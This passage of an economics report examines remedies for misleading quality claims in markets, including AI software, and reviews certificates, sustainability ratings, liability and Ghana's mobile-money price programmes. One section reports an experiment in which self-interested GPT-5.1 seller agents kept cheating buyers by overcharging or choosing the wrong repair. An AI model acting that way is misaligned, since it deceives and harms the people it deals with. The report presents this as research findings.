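These profits exclude the one-off cost of developing the better tool and the cost of the certificate. If both firms sold the basic tool, each would charge $5, serve half the market and earn $2.50 per user in the market. A firm therefore loses money by upgrading when one user in five understands the certificate, even if development is free. With these numbers, upgrading pays only when more than half of users understand it.

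Society would still gain from the upgrade at λ = 0.2. The 40% of users who chose the reliable tool would each be $7 better off, whether or not they had understood the certificate, and running the tool would cost $2 more for each of them. Averaged over all users in the market, the net gain is $2 per user, less five cents because some users end up with a provider that suits them less well. The better tool is worth building if development and certification cost less than $1.95 per user, but neither firm will build it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

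Unlike the simulation, their model gives a reason to combine disclosure with education. Disclosure is worth more when more buyers understand it, as in Fishman and Hagerty's model. A standard format for certificates would also raise λ.

Liability works even if users understand nothing, because it makes the firm pay for part of the harm that an unreliable product causes. In the example with λ = 0.2, liability would have to add more than $3 a month per user to the cost of selling the basic tool before upgrading became profitable, and more still to cover development. A minimum quality standard would ban the basic tool. Zhang and colleagues think that could suit medicine or legal compliance but would be too blunt for casual drafting, where a fast, cheap tool may be good enough. They also suggest reducing liability for certified firms, which would give firms another reason to get certified.

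The model is theoretical, with invented quantities and only two firms. It assumes that users who cannot read the certificate ignore reliability, although in practice they might follow a colleague's advice or trust a brand. The model shows that removing false claims may not be enough to make genuine quality profitable, but it does not show how any policy would reduce those claims, because no firm in it can lie.

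### Outside ratings against a firm's own words

A simple grade is one way to raise λ, since a buyer needs little training to see that gold is better than bronze. The FCA's *Sustainable investing* (2021) describes a test of such grades against firms' own green language. The regulator showed 1,530 people eight pairs of invented investment funds and asked them to choose one fund from each pair or reject both. The funds' pictures, descriptions and strategies were randomly either green or neutral. About half the participants also saw a medal, presented as an objective grade of the fund's sustainability.

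Green pictures and wording had no significant effect on choices. Compared with a medal marked "No positive impact", a bronze medal made people 9% more likely to choose a fund, and silver and gold each made them 13% more likely. When green wording appeared beside a medal that contradicted it, people did not punish the fund for the mismatch, perhaps because they paid little attention to the wording.

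The choices were hypothetical, and the FCA did not check what people thought the medals meant, so some may have read them as marks of general quality. It also could not test a false medal, because the funds were invented and had no true grade. If buyers respond to medals and ignore slogans, a firm has more to gain from a fake medal than from a fake slogan, so the grades need to be verified.

In *How Sustainability Ratings Might Deter "Greenwashing"*, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux (2011) tested what happens when a rating contradicts a company's claims. They showed 122 French adults a website advertising the environmental commitments of an invented furniture retailer. Some participants had first read a newspaper article in which an independent organisation gave the retailer more than eight out of ten for sustainability. Others had read that it scored below two, and a control group saw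 no article.

| Rating | Average opinion of the brand (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Good | 5.5 |
| None | 5.0 |
| Poor | 3.8 |

The poor rating lowered the retailer's score by 1.2 points, while the good one raised it by only 0.5. Participants who saw the poor rating were less likely to think the company sincerely cared about the environment. All groups thought the company also had commercial motives, and this belief did not affect their opinion of the brand.

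The rating in the French experiment covered the retailer's whole record, and nobody told participants whether its specific claims were true. The experiment therefore shows that a low outside rating can damage a brand despite its green advertising, which is slightly different from showing that buyers punish a lie. Everyone saw the advertising, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor rating does more harm to a company that makes green claims than to one that doesn't. The ratings were extreme, and participants read them just before visiting the website. A buyer who saw a middling score weeks earlier would probably react less strongly.

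Li and colleagues cite this experiment where they discuss combining policies, but it tested ratings alone.

### Liability, verification and reputation in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) also compares remedies, using a laboratory experiment in which 936 participants traded such goods. In theory, trade should work well if sellers are liable for failing to solve a buyer's problem, or if buyers can verify which service they received. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, verification had at best a minor effect, and letting sellers build a reputation had little influence.

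In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran a version of this market with AI agents in place of people. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and only the seller knows which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A seller can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.

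If buyers can verify which repair they got, competing sellers should charge 3 for the cheap repair, which costs them 2, and 7 for the expensive one, which costs them 6. They then make a profit of 1 either way and have no reason to choose the wrong repair. A seller who charged 3 and 8 would earn more from the expensive repair and would sell it to everyone. Verification therefore prevents cheating only if buyers compare each price with the seller's cost and avoid sellers whose profit margins differ between the two repairs.

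The AI buyers mostly looked for low prices instead of making that comparison. In single-round markets, trade largely collapsed unless sellers were liable or were instructed to value everyone's total gains. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but self-interested sellers kept cheating. Verification worked no better than no rule, and reputation had small and inconsistent effects. Erlei and Meub did not test liability in the longer markets. All the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and newer models may bargain more cleverly.

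These results are weaker evidence against public exposure than they seem. In the AI markets, buyers knew only how a seller had treated them and had no blacklist or newspaper from which to learn how it had treated others. Liability also requires proof that the seller failed, which can be guaranteed in a laboratory but is often unavailable in court. For software customers, the performance-based contracts described earlier come closest to this kind of liability.

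### A price lesson, a reporting line or both

The best comparison outside a laboratory comes from Ghana, where small shops handle cash deposits and withdrawals for mobile-money accounts. Mobile-money companies set the official fees, but shopkeepers often charge more, and few customers know the correct amount. In *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, Annan (2025) found that information programmes reduced overcharging by 21 percentage points, or 72%.

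An earlier version, Annan's (2023) working paper of the same title, gives the results for each programme. Annan randomly assigned 130 separate local markets to four groups. In one group, customers learned the official fees. In another, they received a free telephone number for reporting overcharging. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. In the first three groups, the researchers told shopkeepers what their customers now knew. About eight months after the programmes ended, trained local residents posed as customers and recorded what shopkeepers charged them.

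| Programme | Markets | Change in overcharged transactions | Change in customers who believed they were not overcharged | Change in customers who saved with mobile money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lesson | 31 | −18.4 points | +10.7 points | +4.7 points |
| Reporting line | 32 | −21.7 points | −4.5 points | +4.2 points |
| Both | 35 | −21.2 points | +12.6 points | +13.1 points |

In the control group, shopkeepers overcharged on 29.4% of transactions. All three programmes cut that rate by more than half, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. According to the paper's introduction, the combined programme reduced overcharging the most, but the paper's table shows a slightly larger reduction for the reporting line. With about 30 shopkeepers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

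The combined programme did better at getting customers to save, probably because it changed both what shopkeepers did and what customers believed. The reporting line alone made shopkeepers more honest, but customers did not notice, since they still could not tell a correct fee from an inflated one. Likewise, honest technology firms gain customers from a crackdown on exaggeration only if buyers can see that the remaining claims are true.

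The programmes hardly hurt shopkeepers' earnings. By Annan's rough calculation, the total fee fell from 1.7% to 1.1% of a transaction, while daily mobile-money sales rose from about 800 to 1,250 Ghanaian cedis. A shopkeeper who kept the whole fee would have earned 13.60 cedis a day before the programmes and 13.75 afterwards. Shopkeepers in the same markets who had not taken part also overcharged less, by about 22 points.

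The experiment does not fully separate the effect of education from that of deterrence. Shopkeepers in the price-lesson group knew that their customers had learned the official fees, so fear of losing business may have mattered as much as the lesson. A lesson that sellers did not know about might have had less effect.

Mobile money also has an official price list, so a customer with a leaflet can prove an overcharge immediately. Buyers of AI software have no similar reference for checking an accuracy claim, so a reporting line would mostly receive suspicions unless someone tested the products.
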